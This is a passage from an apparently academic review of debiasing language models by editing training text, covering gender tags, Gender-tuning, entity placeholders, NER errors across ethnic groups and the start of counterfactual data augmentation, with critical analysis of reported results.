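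The second premise is mostly arithmetic. Suppose that the training text has 100 nurses, of whom 90 are women, and 100 surgeons, of whom 15 are women. Among the 105 women, 90 are nurses, so a model that knows only the pronoun should give "she" an 86 per cent chance of being a nurse. Among the 95 men, 10 are nurses, which makes 11 per cent for "he". With the same tag for everyone, the chance is

P(nurse | PERSON) = (90 + 10) / (105 + 95) = 50 per cent.

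The tag doesn't help distinguish nurses from surgeons, so the classifier has to use the rest of the biography. The calculation covers only the words that the script replaces. A mention of a women's college or a fraternity is a proxy for gender, so it preserves the link between gender and job.

The third premise assumes more than it may seem to. RoBERTa stores a starting vector for every token, and fine-tuning a classifier changes that vector only if the token occurs in the training text. "She" is absent from the tagged biographies, except where the script misses it, so its starting vector stays as it was after pretraining. The later layers do change, because they apply the same weights to every word. They may learn to ignore PERSON, but that does not guarantee they will ignore "she" when it appears in the test. Experiments in other papers test the first and third premises directly.

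Deleting "he" and "she" also removes any link between pronouns and jobs from the training text, so this argument does not favor tags over deletion. But tags keep the sentences grammatical. "PERSON was training as a dentist" is closer to the sentences that RoBERTa saw in pretraining than "was training as a dentist". Testing whether this matters requires comparing tags with deletions of exactly the same words.

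### How much the tag adds

Moslemi and Zouaq made this comparison and several others. The table gives their results for RoBERTa as percentages. An atypical job is one they associate with the other gender, such as surgeon for a woman. The column after the one for atypical jobs shows how often the classifier wrongly gave people a job typical of their gender, such as nurse for a woman who works as a doctor.

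| Biographies used for training | FNED | FPED | True positive rate, atypical jobs | False positive rate, typical jobs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 4.81 | 0.107 | 72.14 | 0.729 | 84.97 |
| Scrubbed | 3.64 | 0.109 | 73.21 | 0.723 | 84.65 |
| Same words tagged | 3.69 | 0.100 | 73.43 | 0.709 | 84.79 |
| Pronouns and possessives tagged | 3.97 | 0.105 | 73.29 | 0.715 | 84.82 |
| Wider list of gendered terms tagged | 3.56 | 0.107 | 73.89 | 0.715 | 84.75 |
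| Stereotyped adjectives tagged | 4.04 | 0.112 | 73.46 | 0.722 | 84.79 |
| Stereotyped jobs tagged | 4.46 | 0.007 | 71.71 | 0.834 | 83.07 |

With two genders, the false negative equality difference (FNED) is roughly the gap between the rates at which the classifier misses men's and women's occupations. Scrubbing, which deletes gendered words, lowers FNED by 1.17 points, while tagging the same words lowers it by 1.12. Tagging does slightly better than scrubbing on the other measures of bias, and its accuracy is 0.14 percentage points higher, or 14 more correct biographies in every 10,000. The figures are averages of three runs, but Moslemi and Zouaq don't report the spread between runs, and differences this small could easily be noise.

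The wider list has the lowest FNED, at 3.56, and Moslemi and Zouaq call this version "TagDebias" in all their later tests. It includes words that scrubbing leaves in place, such as "lady". Such words matter to a classifier, and *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (2024) uses the scrubbed biographies to measure the influence of words like "mother" once the pronouns are gone. But the wider list's FNED is only 0.13 points lower than the result of tagging just the scrubbed words. Scrubbing, which removes the first name and eleven other words, achieves 94 per cent of the reduction that TagDebias does.

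Replacing pronouns and possessives alone accounts for about two thirds of the reduction. Most of the rest seems to come from replacing names and titles, which lowers FNED from 3.97 to 3.69. This order makes sense because nearly every biography has pronouns, and far fewer mention a wife or a mother.

The practical benefit is modest. Out of 1,000 people in atypical jobs, the TagDebias model correctly identifies the occupations of about 739, compared with 721 for the untreated model. Overall, it classifies about two fewer biographies per 1,000 correctly. Its FNED of 3.56 is still 74 per cent of the value before the edit, so most of the gap between men and women remains when the model processes ordinary text.

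Tagging adjectives doesn't help. It gives an FNED of 4.04, higher than tagging pronouns and possessives alone, and an FPED (the corresponding difference in false positives) slightly above that of the untreated model. An adjective such as "caring" may carry a stereotype, but it also describes the work, and both genders can use it.

Tagging jobs lowered accuracy by 1.9 points and F1, averaged over occupations of very different sizes, from 79.16 to 76.54. The model recognised fewer people in atypical jobs than the untreated model did, and it more often gave people a typical job by mistake. This is probably because a biography often names the person's job, or a closely related one, after the opening sentence. A model trained on text with JOB-TITLE in place of these words never learns to use the most helpful word in the biography. The classifier has to identify the person's job, and gender is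 irrelevant to that task.

The same model has the lowest FPED, at 0.007, compared with 0.100 to 0.112 for the others. By this measure alone, tagging jobs would be the fairest edit in the table. The figure could be a misprint. Even if it is correct, it means only that the model's false positives, which are more common than before in typical jobs, are spread evenly between men and women. Moslemi and Zouaq sensibly give the figure little weight and conclude that tagging jobs could make a model less fair.

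### Who comes near the top

TagDebias looks much better in a test that resembles recruitment. Moslemi and Zouaq used the models to rank biographies for each occupation and recorded what share of the top places went to the gender they consider typical of that occupation. They count 50 per cent as fair.

| Places counted | Unedited | Scrubbed | TagDebias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5 | 63.57 | 60.36 | 50.00 |
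| Top 10 | 65.71 | 57.86 | 52.50 |
| Top 15 | 62.50 | 59.43 | 50.50 |
| Top 20 | 60.71 | 58.75 | 51.25 |
| Top 25 | 59.57 | 61.14 | 52.29 |
| Top 30 | 59.54 | 58.79 | 51.86 |
| Average | 61.93 | 59.39 | 51.40 |

The top tens for the 28 occupations contain 280 places. The typical gender filled 184 of them with the untreated model, 162 after scrubbing and 147 after tagging. An even split would be 140. If each place were decided by a coin toss, the count would usually fall within 17 of 140, so the tagged model's result is consistent with a fair ranking and the untreated model's clearly isn't. The normalised discounted difference (rND) was also lowest for the tagged model at every cut-off.

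The advantage over scrubbing is less certain. In the top tens it is 15 places, a difference that could easily arise by chance. In the top thirties it is about 58 places out of 840, which would rarely happen by chance. However, the results at the six cut-offs are not independent, because each longer list includes everyone on the shorter ones.

Tagging and scrubbing differ surprisingly much here given that their FNED scores are almost the same, perhaps because a ranking depends on much finer differences than a classification does. A classifier may give hundreds of biographies a probability above 0.99 of belonging to a surgeon. All of them count as surgeons, so a slight increase in probability from the word "he" doesn't change the classification scores, but it can move a biography from fortieth to third in the ranking. If this is right, tests that only count correct answers underestimate both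 the bias and the benefit of removing it.

Moslemi and Zouaq's ranking test doesn't establish that the tags are responsible for the result. It compares TagDebias with scrubbing, but TagDebias both covers more words and replaces them with tags instead of deleting them. The test leaves out the model that would separate these two differences, in which exactly the scrubbed words are tagged. Deleting the wider list of words might have worked just as well.

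The 50 per cent target suits a pool with equal numbers of equally qualified men and women. In Bias in Bios as a whole, women are about 15 per cent of the surgeons, so a top 20 drawn from that pool with ten women would favour women heavily. An employer may want that, but it is a different aim from making the top of the list resemble the applicants.

### The list of men's and women's jobs

The ranking test and the columns for typical and atypical jobs depend on a list that assigns 18 of the 28 occupations to men and 10 to women. Moslemi and Zouaq say they based it on American labour statistics. Some of the less obvious labels are right. For example, accountants are on the women's list, and women made up 62.0 per cent of accountants and auditors in 2021, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed persons by detailed occupation, sex, race, and Hispanic or Latino ethnicity*.

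The women's list also includes pastors, almost certainly by mistake. According to Data USA's *Clergy*, women made up 19.3 per cent of American clergy in 2022, and *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* treats pastor as a male-dominated occupation in these same biographies. The error may come from a small neighbouring category in the statistics, Data USA's *Religious workers, all other*, which was 63.5 per cent women in 2024.

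A wrong label reverses the result for that job. If men took 80 per cent of the top places for pastors, the test would record a share of 20 per cent for the "typical" gender, and the job would seem to go against the stereotype. Over 28 occupations, this would lower the average by 60/28, or about 2.1 points. If an edit then cut the men's share to 50 per cent, the recorded figure would rise when it should fall. The mistake would therefore make TagDebias look less effective than it was, so it can't explain the improvement from 61.9 to 51.4.

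Other labels are doubtful because the job has no clear gender majority. *Advancing Fairness in Natural Language Processing* (2024) describes professors and journalists as fairly balanced in Bias in Bios, but both are on the men's list. Each is only one of 28 occupations in the ranking test. Professors could affect the classification scores more, since they make up about 30 per cent of the biographies and every woman among them counts as having an atypical job. The same thesis reports that a program can guess a person's gender from their occupation with 62 per cent accuracy. Always guessing "man" would be right about 54 per cent of the time, so the two lists suggest a much sharper division than the data contain. FNED and FPED compare men with women directly, so they do not need the lists.

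### Scores from inside the model

Moslemi and Zouaq also ran two intrinsic tests. The first, SEAT, compares sentence vectors to measure six associations between gender (represented by names or by words like "he" and "she") and careers, mathematics or science as opposed to family or art. A negative score means the association runs against the stereotype.

| SEAT test | RoBERTa before fine-tuning | Unedited biographies | Scrubbed | TagDebias |
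|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, career and family | 0.92 | 1.55 | 1.23 | 1.42 |
| Words, career and family | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| Words, mathematics and art | 0.98 | 1.40 | −0.54 | −0.54 |
| Names, mathematics and art | 1.46 | 1.42 | 0.68 | −0.37 |
| Words, science and art | 0.81 | 1.13 | −0.09 | −0.03 |
| Names, science and art | 1.26 | 0.77 | 1.13 | 0.10 |
| Average size | 0.938 | 1.160 | 0.643 | 0.417 |

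The column for unedited biographies mostly explains why the average is lower even though the association of names with career and family is stronger. Fine-tuning on biographies, edited or not, strengthens that association, and tagging reduces the increase a little, from 1.55 to 1.42. Scrubbing reduces it more, even though it deletes only the first name while TagDebias replaces the whole name.

TagDebias averages better than scrubbing largely because of one test. The score for associating names with science and art drops from 1.13 to 0.10, which accounts for three quarters of the total improvement. A method that removed gender from the model's representations should improve the six tests more evenly. Since SEAT behaves erratically with models like BERT, the average is weak evidence for either edit.

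The table in *TagDebias* also includes counterfactual data augmentation (CDA), which adds a copy of the text with the genders swapped. CDA averages 0.752 there, well above the 0.417 for tagging. The CDA average comes from *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques* (Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy, 2021), but seems to reflect a copying error. The survey gives 0.848 for words with mathematics and art, which *TagDebias* lists as 0.08, and an average of 0.880.

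The correction makes CDA look worse, so it does not change the ranking of the methods. A larger problem is that the two models were trained differently. Meade and colleagues continued RoBERTa's masked-word training for 2,000 steps on swapped text from a tenth of English Wikipedia. They did not train it on biographies or teach it to classify anything before the SEAT test. A fair comparison would fine-tune one copy of RoBERTa on tagged biographies and another on swapped ones, with the same settings, but Moslemi and Zouaq did not do this.

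### A classifier that has to guess words

The other intrinsic test, CrowS-Pairs, requires a model to predict hidden words, which a classifier no longer does. RoBERTa's many layers turn a text into vectors, and a final part, called a head, turns a vector into a probability for every word in the vocabulary. To make a classifier, researchers normally replace this head with one that has an output for each occupation. The fine-tuned model can then assign a 90 per cent probability to a biography being a nurse's, but it can't assign one to a hidden word such as "football".

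Running CrowS-Pairs requires putting a word-predicting head back on the model. The original head would receive vectors that fine-tuning has changed, and a new one would start with random weights, so it could not predict English words without training. Moslemi and Zouaq do not say which they used, or whether they solved the problem another way. This matters because a model that chooses at random also gets the ideal score of 50. A model could move towards 50 by losing its stereotypes or by losing its ability to predict words, and they report no test of that ability.

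Their RoBERTa score went from 54.96 before fine-tuning to 45.42 with unedited biographies and 47.33 with tagged ones. The last two scores differ by five pairs out of 262. The tagged model's overall score is close to 50 only because its two parts, 37 and 63 per cent, offset each other.

The tagged model preferred the sentence about the advantaged group in 165 of the 262 pairs, or 63 per cent, using Nangia and colleagues' definition of the parts. The model fine-tuned on unedited biographies did so in 56 per cent of pairs, and the scrubbed one in 53 per cent. The tagged model's preference was therefore the strongest of the three, and well beyond what chance would produce.

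The results for BERT were better. Its score fell from 57.25 with unedited biographies to 54.58 with scrubbed ones and 53.05 with tagged ones, and the last score is an improvement of 11 pairs over the untreated classifier. The two parts of that score are 52.20 and 54.37, so the lower total is not due to opposite biases cancelling out. ALBERT behaved more like RoBERTa, with a total close to 50 but parts of 40 and 62.

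### Gender-tuning

*Gender-tuning* (Ghanbarzadeh, Huang and colleagues, 2023) has the best SEAT average in Moslemi and Zouaq's comparison, ahead of their own method. It hides the gendered words in each batch of training examples and uses a masked language model to fill the gaps. A classifier then has to give the altered text the same label as the original. For example, a review that praises a "powerful actor" should still count as positive if "actor" becomes "actress".

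Both models learn from a joint loss,

L = α · L(perturb) + (1 − α) · L(fine-tune),

where L(perturb) is the loss for guessing the hidden word, L(fine-tune) is the loss for the label and α is 0.7. Suppose the hidden word is "actress" and the masked model gives it a probability of only 0.05, preferring "trauma", which is one of the paper's examples of a bad replacement. L(perturb) is −ln 0.05, or 3.0. If the classifier gives the right label a probability of 0.95, L(fine-tune) is 0.05, and the joint loss is 0.7 × 3.0 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 2.1. The classifier has done its job, but the loss is still high, so both models go on learning.

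Ghanbarzadeh and colleagues believe that this also stops the method from picking up new stereotypes. If "angry black actor" becomes "angry black woman", the classifier may get the label right because of a stereotype, but they expect L(perturb) to be large because "woman" and "actor" are far apart in meaning. In its usual form, though, this loss depends only on the probability of the original word, not on how close the replacement is to it in meaning. If the masked model gives "actor" a probability of 0.5 and "actress" 0.45, the loss for a hidden "actress" is −ln 0.45, or about 0.8, and it would be smaller if the model gave "actress" a higher probability. The loss therefore rewards the model for restoring the original gendered word, which is the opposite of breaking that word's link with the rest of the sentence.

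In a sample of 300 examples from Gender-tuning, 46 per cent became neutral, as when "woman" turned into "person", and 17 per cent switched gender. Another 29 per cent got the original word back, 7 per cent got a different word of the same gender, and 1 per cent got a marker for an unknown word. So Gender-tuning is partly learned tagging and partly swapping, and over a third of its replacements leave the gender unchanged. Ghanbarzadeh and colleagues reply that the classifier was wrong on 60 per cent of the examples with a restored word, so the joint loss stayed high and training on them continued. That error rate can only have held for part of the training, since the finished classifiers were right over 90 per cent of the time on two of the three tasks.

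The tasks were to judge whether a sentence from a film review is positive, whether a sentence is grammatical, and whether a passage answers a question. Gender-tuning had a lower SEAT average and slightly higher accuracy than ordinary fine-tuning on all three tasks, with both BERT and RoBERTa. With BERT, it also beat two methods that alter sentence vectors.

The joint loss seems to be important. For RoBERTa on the grammar task, the average was 0.210 with ordinary fine-tuning and 0.166 with Gender-tuning, but 0.518 when the models learned only from the label. Training on the replacements first and the labels afterwards gave 0.273. One control makes the scores harder to interpret. When the program replaced a random 5 per cent of the tokens, BERT's average on the question task fell from 0.365 to 0.178. Gender-tuning lowered it to 0.091, so an edit that doesn't target gender achieved more than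 half of the improvement.

### Comparing the two methods

Moslemi and Zouaq compared TagDebias with Gender-tuning on the grammar task, using CoLA, a collection of 10,657 sentences. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on a tagged copy of it and measured a SEAT average of 0.338, or 0.294 when they left names untagged. They took the Gender-tuning score of 0.166 from Ghanbarzadeh and colleagues. They describe their own scores as a significant improvement over tagging the biographies, but concede that tags alone do not seem to be enough.

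They did not fine-tune RoBERTa on CoLA without tags, so they could not show what the tags contributed. Ghanbarzadeh and colleagues did, and their average SEAT score of 0.210 is lower than that of either tagged model. On these figures, learning to judge grammar removes most of RoBERTa's original score of 0.938 without any treatment for bias, and the tags may have made the bias worse. Gender-tuning itself accounts only for the further drop from 0.210 to 0.166, and within that average, the association of gendered words with science and art rose from 0.32 to 0.70.

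The two sets of numbers are not strictly comparable either. Ghanbarzadeh and colleagues used a learning rate ten times higher, which moves a model further from its pretrained state in the same number of passes through the data. An untagged model trained with Moslemi and Zouaq's settings might have scored well above 0.210, in which case the tags would account for some of the reduction. The result for names is evidence against this. If the tags had lowered the scores, leaving names untagged should have worsened results on the three tests that use names, but results improved slightly on two and got slightly worse on the third.

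A low SEAT score on a grammar task also doesn't show that a model would treat job applicants fairly. Ghanbarzadeh and colleagues measured bias only with SEAT, so it is unknown whether Gender-tuning would narrow the gap between men and women in Bias in Bios. TagDebias does have results from a task where the bias could hurt someone, and its ranking test is much better evidence for it than any of the intrinsic scores.

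No one appears to have published a replication of that test. In December 2025 the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language processing, listed no later paper by Moslemi. Moslemi and Zouaq had planned to combine tags with masked-word training, which Gender-tuning also uses, and to try them on large language models. Two smaller experiments would settle more about the tags themselves: ranking the biographies with a model trained on text from which the wider list of words had been deleted, and fine-tuning RoBERTa on untagged CoLA sentences at the original learning rate.

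## Replacing names and other entities with placeholders

Unlike type tags, numbered placeholders such as PERSON1 and PERSON2 remove names but still distinguish the people in a text. Researchers have mostly used these placeholders for purposes other than reducing social bias, and only the oldest experiment below measured social bias.

### What a name gives away

A first name usually signals gender, and a full name often signals ethnicity. Dasanaike (2026), in *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*, gave language models the names of American voters, and the best result matched the voters' self-reported race 84.7 per cent of the time. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, cite a 2004 field experiment in which employers called back applicants with White-associated names about 50 per cent more often than comparable applicants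 with Black-associated names.

Apart from any stereotype, models also process names differently because a tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, may keep "Emily" whole but split "Emilee" into "Emi" and "lee". Nayeem and Rafiei checked 12 tokenizers. Among fairly common names, 64.8 per cent of those typical of White men were a single token in at least one tokenizer, compared with 12.1 per cent of those typical of Black women. They then paired whole names with split ones from the same group, matched for frequency and length. Whether a name was split predicted differences in how strongly the models' inner layers favoured approving adjectives in prompts about hiring and lending. Nayeem and Rafiei don't claim that splitting causes the difference, since whole names may also have appeared more often in the training text.

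Language models can associate a common first name with a famous person who has it. In *You are grounded!*, Shwartz, Rudinger and Tafjord (2020) gave GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, only the word "Donald", and it predicted "Trump" as the next word with a probability of 71 per cent. The probability was 99 per cent after an opening about a CNN report, and still 34 per cent when the sentence introduced Donald as the writer's best friend. The model's texts about a "Donald" were also more negative than usual, averaging 0.55 on an automatic rating of negativity, compared with 0.33 across all names.

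These traces can change a model's answers. Shwartz and colleagues wrote 26 question templates, each about two people, and swapped the two names. RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned to answer questions about a passage, changed its answer in 9.8 per cent of the swaps, and in 34.6 per cent of those involving "Hillary". After fine-tuning on a different task, whose examples use many names without referring to anyone in particular, the rate was only 2.5 per cent. So some kinds of fine-tuning may undo part of the damage. Placeholders should prevent it altogether, because PERSON1 refers to a different person in each document.

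### Placeholders in coreference training

In 2018, Zhao and colleagues used placeholders when swapping gendered words in the training text of coreference systems. Swapping only the pronoun would turn "John went to his house" into "John went to her house", where "her" seems to refer to someone other than John. They therefore first ran a named-entity recognition program and replaced each named entity with a label such as E1 or E2, so that in "E1 went to her house", "her" can still refer to E1.

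They tested a neural system on WinoBias, whose sentences refer to people only by occupation. The gaps in the table are differences in F1 between stereotyped and reversed sentences.

| Changes made before training | Gap when only meaning helps | Gap when grammar decides | F1 on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 13.5 | 67.7 |
| Placeholders | 21.3 | 16.1 | 66.4 |
| Placeholders, less biased word vectors | 7.9 | 0.9 | 66.5 |
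| Placeholders, swapped genders | 5.9 | 2.8 | 66.2 |
| All three | 1.1 | 2.1 | 66.3 |

Placeholders alone closed a fifth of the first gap and widened the second. This isn't surprising, because they leave in the text two patterns that don't depend on names. In OntoNotes, the corpus the system learned from, over 80 per cent of the entities with a gendered pronoun are male, and mentions of men include a job title more than twice as often as mentions of women.

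The placeholders also account for nearly all of the small loss on ordinary text. Zhao and colleagues never swapped the genders while leaving the names in place, so their results don't show whether the placeholders improved fairness in the combined versions. The placeholders may have been useful mainly for keeping the swapped sentences grammatical.

### Names and the similarity of texts

A text embedding is a single vector that represents a whole passage. Search engines and plagiarism checkers compare these vectors to find passages with similar meanings, but names can distort the comparison. *What is in a name?* (Manchanda and Shivaswamy, 2025) gives an example with three stories. In the first, Alejandro examines an injured bird and feeds it. In the second, Jelani does the same, described in different words. In the third, Alejandro hunts the bird and eats it. For 13 of the 14 embedding models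 tested, the first story's vector was closer to the third's than to the second's.

Manchanda and Shivaswamy use "name bias" to mean this sensitivity to names of any kind, and they did not measure how a model treats social groups. Ethnicity doesn't fully explain the effect. When they replaced the names in book summaries with others from a single country (Spain, France or India), the average cosine similarity between versions of the same summary, which would be 1 if names made no difference, ranged from 0.75 to 0.93, depending on the model and the country.

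Their remedy requires no training. They used two generative models, Gemini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to delete the names of people, places and organisations from a text, leaving pronouns in place, before passing it to an embedding model. Because this method deletes names instead of replacing them with placeholders, it can leave fragments like "and are two mighty rivers".

Their first test had ten sets of three passages, written like the bird stories so that the names make the wrong pair look similar. The score is the AUC, here the proportion of comparisons in which a pair with the same meaning gets a higher similarity than a pair with different meanings. Ten pairs of each kind make 100 comparisons. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large got 21 of them right with the names in place and all 100 without them. When all the passages in a set shared the same names, every model got at least 92 right, which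 confirms that the names were the problem. But because the ten sets were designed to mislead, the test gives little evidence of how often this happens in practice.

The second test used SummEval, a collection of 100 texts with machine-written summaries that people had rated for relevance. Deleting names raised the rank correlation between the similarity scores and the human ratings for 13 of the 14 models. For all-distilroberta-v1, it rose from 0.245 to 0.327. The four models that had done best on the original text benefited least. Three gained 0.016 or less, and voyage-3-lite fell from 0.359 to 0.322. Names are part of what a text is about, and better embedding models seem to benefit less from deleting them.

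### Pretraining on placeholders

*Knowledgeless Language Models*, by Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), is the fullest test of entity placeholders so far, because its models are trained only on the edited text. Cohen and colleagues wanted models that rely on the documents a user supplies instead of imperfectly memorized facts.

Their script uses a tagger from Flair, a language-processing package, to find 11 types of entity, including people, organisations, places and events. It replaces each one with its type and a number, such as PERSON184, but leaves dates and quantities unchanged. Two mentions get the same placeholder only if the names are identical, so "Barack Obama" and "President Obama" normally get different ones. Each placeholder is a single token, so the names that the tagger finds no longer differ in whether they are kept whole or split. When somebody uses the finished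 model, the same script replaces the names in the input and then puts the real ones back into the output.

Cohen and colleagues trained pairs of models with the same design, settings and amount of text, one on the original corpus and one on the edited corpus. The models had between 135 million and 3 billion parameters. These are the accuracies, in per cent, for a pair with 1.7 billion parameters and 2.5 billion tokens of training text:

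| Test | Original text | Placeholders |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA (facts), no text supplied | 34.7 | 3.9 |
| SQuAD (reading questions), no text supplied | 33.4 | 1.8 |
| LAMA, text supplied | 43.2 | 48.5 |
| SQuAD, text supplied | 55.9 | 59.8 |

The edited model had almost no knowledge of the world but was slightly better at reading comprehension. Some of the drop in its closed-book score could in principle come from the test, since the script would also turn "Where was Barack Obama born?" into "Where was PERSON74 born?", which no model could answer. But Cohen and colleagues list the same average closed-book score, 2.9, for a version without placeholders at the time of use, which suggests that the facts are missing from the model.

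The placeholders seem to have an effect beyond that of damaging the text. Hiding random tokens at the same rate lowered the average closed-book score only from 34.1 to 28.7. In another comparison, where models answered from retrieved Wikipedia passages, the model trained on the original text scored 35.7 and the model trained on text with placeholders scored 44.9. Replacing each entity with a random one of the same type, which resembles swapping names, gave a score of 38.1.

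The effect also depends on when placeholders are introduced. When Cohen and colleagues continued training a model on text with placeholders after it had learned from ordinary text, its closed-book score fell only from 34.1 to 28.5. If social associations behave like facts, training on edited text after pretraining will leave most of them in place. All of these models are small, and the largest corpus had 20 billion tokens, less than a hundredth of what the first OLMo 7B was trained on.

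### What placeholders leave in the text

Cohen and colleagues do not test for social bias in the paper or its 14 appendices, but their scheme would probably help with some kinds of it. One of the 11 entity types covers nationalities and religious or political groups, so words such as "Mexican" and "Muslim" are replaced with placeholders, as people's names are. A model trained on this text has little chance to learn to link "Muslim" with violence, as long as the tagger finds the word.

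Cohen and colleagues kept "he" and "she" because they consider pronouns a basic part of language that the model should learn, though they acknowledge that the model may learn gender bias from them. They also kept other gendered words, such as "wife" and "Ms".

Placeholders could even strengthen the link between jobs and pronouns. Take 100 biographies of nurses, 90 of them women, in which the name comes first and a pronoun follows. A model that reads "Clara" can predict "she" almost with certainty, and the word "nurse" adds very little. A model that reads PERSON1 has to rely on "nurse", and its loss is lowest when it gives "she" a probability of 90 per cent. The edited text therefore provides a stronger training signal for the stereotype. The coreference results of Zhao and colleagues are mixed, since one gap widened and the other narrowed. Cohen and colleagues plan to release their models,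 which would make it easy to test this by comparing the probability of "she" after "PERSON1 is a nurse, and" with its probability after real names in the matched model.

A text can also identify people without naming them, for example as "the 44th President". To measure how much of this information the models encode, Cohen and colleagues trained a simple classifier to identify an entity from a model's internal vectors. It was right 78.4 per cent of the time for the ordinary model and 52.1 per cent for the knowledgeless one. They don't report the accuracy expected from guessing, but the drop is much smaller than the one in closed-book answers. Descriptions can also reveal a person's group, and placeholders don't remove them.

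### Whose names the tagger misses

Placeholders can only replace the entities that the NER program finds. Cohen and colleagues checked 50 documents by hand and estimated that their program had found about 87 per cent of the entity mentions. They argue that the missed mentions are mostly rare names, which carry little of the knowledge in the corpus. This is less reassuring for social bias, because a name rare in English text may be common in a minority group.

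Mishra, He and Belli (2020), in *Assessing Demographic Bias in Named Entity Recognition*, put 123 first names from eight groups into the same sentences, such as "Alya told Jasmine that Andrew could pay with cash", and counted how often six taggers recognised the names as people. Mansfield, Paullada and Howell (2022), in *Behind the Mask*, ran a similar test on three products that hide personal information. They used 32 sentences from customer-service chats and much longer lists of names, including first names from New York birth records. The table gives the percentage of names that each program missed. The names and sentences differ between the two studies, so only comparisons within a row are fair.

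| Program | Black women | Black men | White women | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Mishra and colleagues* | | | | |
| spaCy 2.1, small | 70 | 65 | 44 | 23 |
| spaCy 2.1, large | 11 | 22 | 4 | 7 |
| Tagger with ELMo vectors | 11 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| *Mansfield and colleagues* | | | | |
| Amazon Comprehend | 30 | 27 | 26 | 28 |
| Google Data Loss Prevention | 63 | 47 | 33 | 25 |
| Microsoft Presidio, with RoBERTa | 35 | 29 | 25 | 27 |

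The small spaCy model missed Black women's names three times as often as White men's. The ELMo tagger, which builds its vectors from a word's letters, had the most even miss rates across groups. Its rate was lowest for Muslim men's names and highest for Muslim women's, at 19 per cent. Using word vectors already treated for gender and ethnic bias did not help. A tagger that used them missed 30 per cent of Black women's names and 4 per cent of White women's.

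Mishra and colleagues attribute part of the inequality to the training data. In CoNLL03, a standard corpus for training taggers, the White men's names on their list occur 148 times, while the Black women's names do not occur at all. But more occurrences did not always mean better results. The White women's names occur only 17 times, yet a tagger trained on CoNLL03 with GloVe word vectors found 97 per cent of them. The Hispanic men's names occur 89 times, and the same tagger found 79 per cent, its worst result. Some of those names have other meanings, and even the ELMo tagger often labelled Santiago as a place.

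Mansfield and colleagues found the same difficulty on a larger scale. The three products missed 42 per cent of names that are also ordinary words or places, compared with 24 per cent of other names. Short names were also harder to detect, and many of the Asian names missed most often have two letters, such as "In" and "Do". Neither problem fully explains the differences between groups. The products missed "Egypt", a Black woman's name in the data, more often than "Georgia", a White woman's name, though both are also places.

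The group whose names are missed most often varies. On a set of names matched for frequency, Amazon's product missed 20 per cent of the Black-associated names, 21 per cent of the White-associated ones and 28 per cent of the Hispanic ones, though only 20 of the names in that set were Black-associated. On another set, Google's product missed 51 per cent of Asian and Pacific Islander names and 19 per cent of White ones. Full names are easier to detect. All three products missed between 7 and 13 per cent of the names of members of Congress. A biography that gives a full name once and then only the first name will therefore contain both easy and hard names to detect.

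Newer taggers still have trouble with unusual names. Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, collected over 12,000 real names that differ by one letter from something that isn't a person. "Albanir", for example, is a rare Brazilian name close to "Albania". They put the names into short passages where either meaning would make sense. GPT-5-mini found 86 per cent of them, compared with 99.6 per cent of popular American first names. A Flair tagger closely related to the one that Cohen and colleagues used found 83 and 96.5 per cent, so it missed the unusual names about five times as often. The passages are deliberately hard. Human volunteers recognised only about two thirds of the names in a selection that language models often get wrong. Pham and colleagues sorted the names by spelling, not ethnicity, so it is still unclear how much current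 taggers' accuracy differs between ethnic groups.

### How unequal errors preserve a stereotype

Suppose a corpus mentions 1,000 people by name, 100 Black women and 900 White men. A low-paid job appears beside 30 per cent of the women's names and 10 per cent of the men's, a gap of 20 percentage points. If the tagger found every name, the job would appear beside 12 per cent of all placeholders, and the model could not use names to tell the groups apart.

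At the error rates of the small spaCy model, the tagger misses the names of 70 of the women and 207 of the men. It replaces the names of the other 30 women and 693 men, and the job appears beside 9 + 69.3 = 78.3 of these 723 placeholders, or 10.8 per cent. Black women were a tenth of the people in the original text but are a quarter of those whose names are still visible, so a placeholder is now a weak sign that someone is a White man.

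Assume that the model learns these proportions exactly, recognises a person's group from any visible name, and later reads text that the same tagger has edited. The average gap between its predictions for the two groups is then

gap = m₁(b − q) + m₂(q − w),

where m₁ and m₂ are the shares of Black women's and White men's names that the tagger misses, b and w are the original proportions of 30 and 10 per cent, and q is the proportion for placeholders. With q at 10.8 per cent, the gap is 0.70 × 19.2 + 0.23 × 0.8 = 13.6 points. About two thirds of the stereotype survives an edit that removed 72 per cent of the names.

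| Black women's names missed | White men's names missed | Gap left, out of 20 points |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | 13% | 2.6 |
| 35% (Presidio) | 27% | 6.9 |
| 50% | 9% | 9.5 |
| 63% (Google) | 25% | 12.2 |
| 70% (spaCy, small) | 23% | 13.6 |

The gap depends almost entirely on the error rate for the smaller group. Because most placeholders stand for White men, q is close to w and the second term nearly vanishes. The rows with error rates of 13 and 13 per cent and of 50 and 9 per cent have the same overall recall, 87 per cent, which is also the estimate for the tagger of Cohen and colleagues, but the gap is almost four times as large in the second row. An overall recall figure therefore can't show that an edit treats groups equally, and a sample of 50 documents is probably too small to give reliable figures for each group.

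Real training is more complicated, because a model also learns less from a name it sees less often. Cohen and colleagues varied the share of detected entities that they replaced. Average closed-book accuracy was 34.1 per cent with none replaced, 20.9 with half, 9.0 with three quarters and 2.9 with all of them. If social associations weaken at a similar rate, the model would still learn well over half of what it otherwise would have about a group whose names the tagger misses half the time, while its associations with a group whose names are well recognised would nearly disappear. Lists of names from under-represented groups could help the tagger catch more of them, but many of those names are also ordinary words or places, so a script that relied on such a list would also replace countries and common nouns as if they were people.

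## Swapping gendered words and names

Swapping gendered words and names aims to make each job occur equally often with men and women. Unlike type tags and placeholders, which hide who a text is about, swapping leaves every person with a name and a gender. Lu and colleagues introduced the method in 2018 as counterfactual data augmentation (CDA). Later versions differ mainly in which words they swap and in whether they use a dictionary or a language model to produce the new sentence.

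### Counterfactual data augmentation

CDA gives the swapped copy c(x) of each training example x the same correct answer y, so the new training set is

D ∪ {(c(x), y) for every (x, y) in D}.

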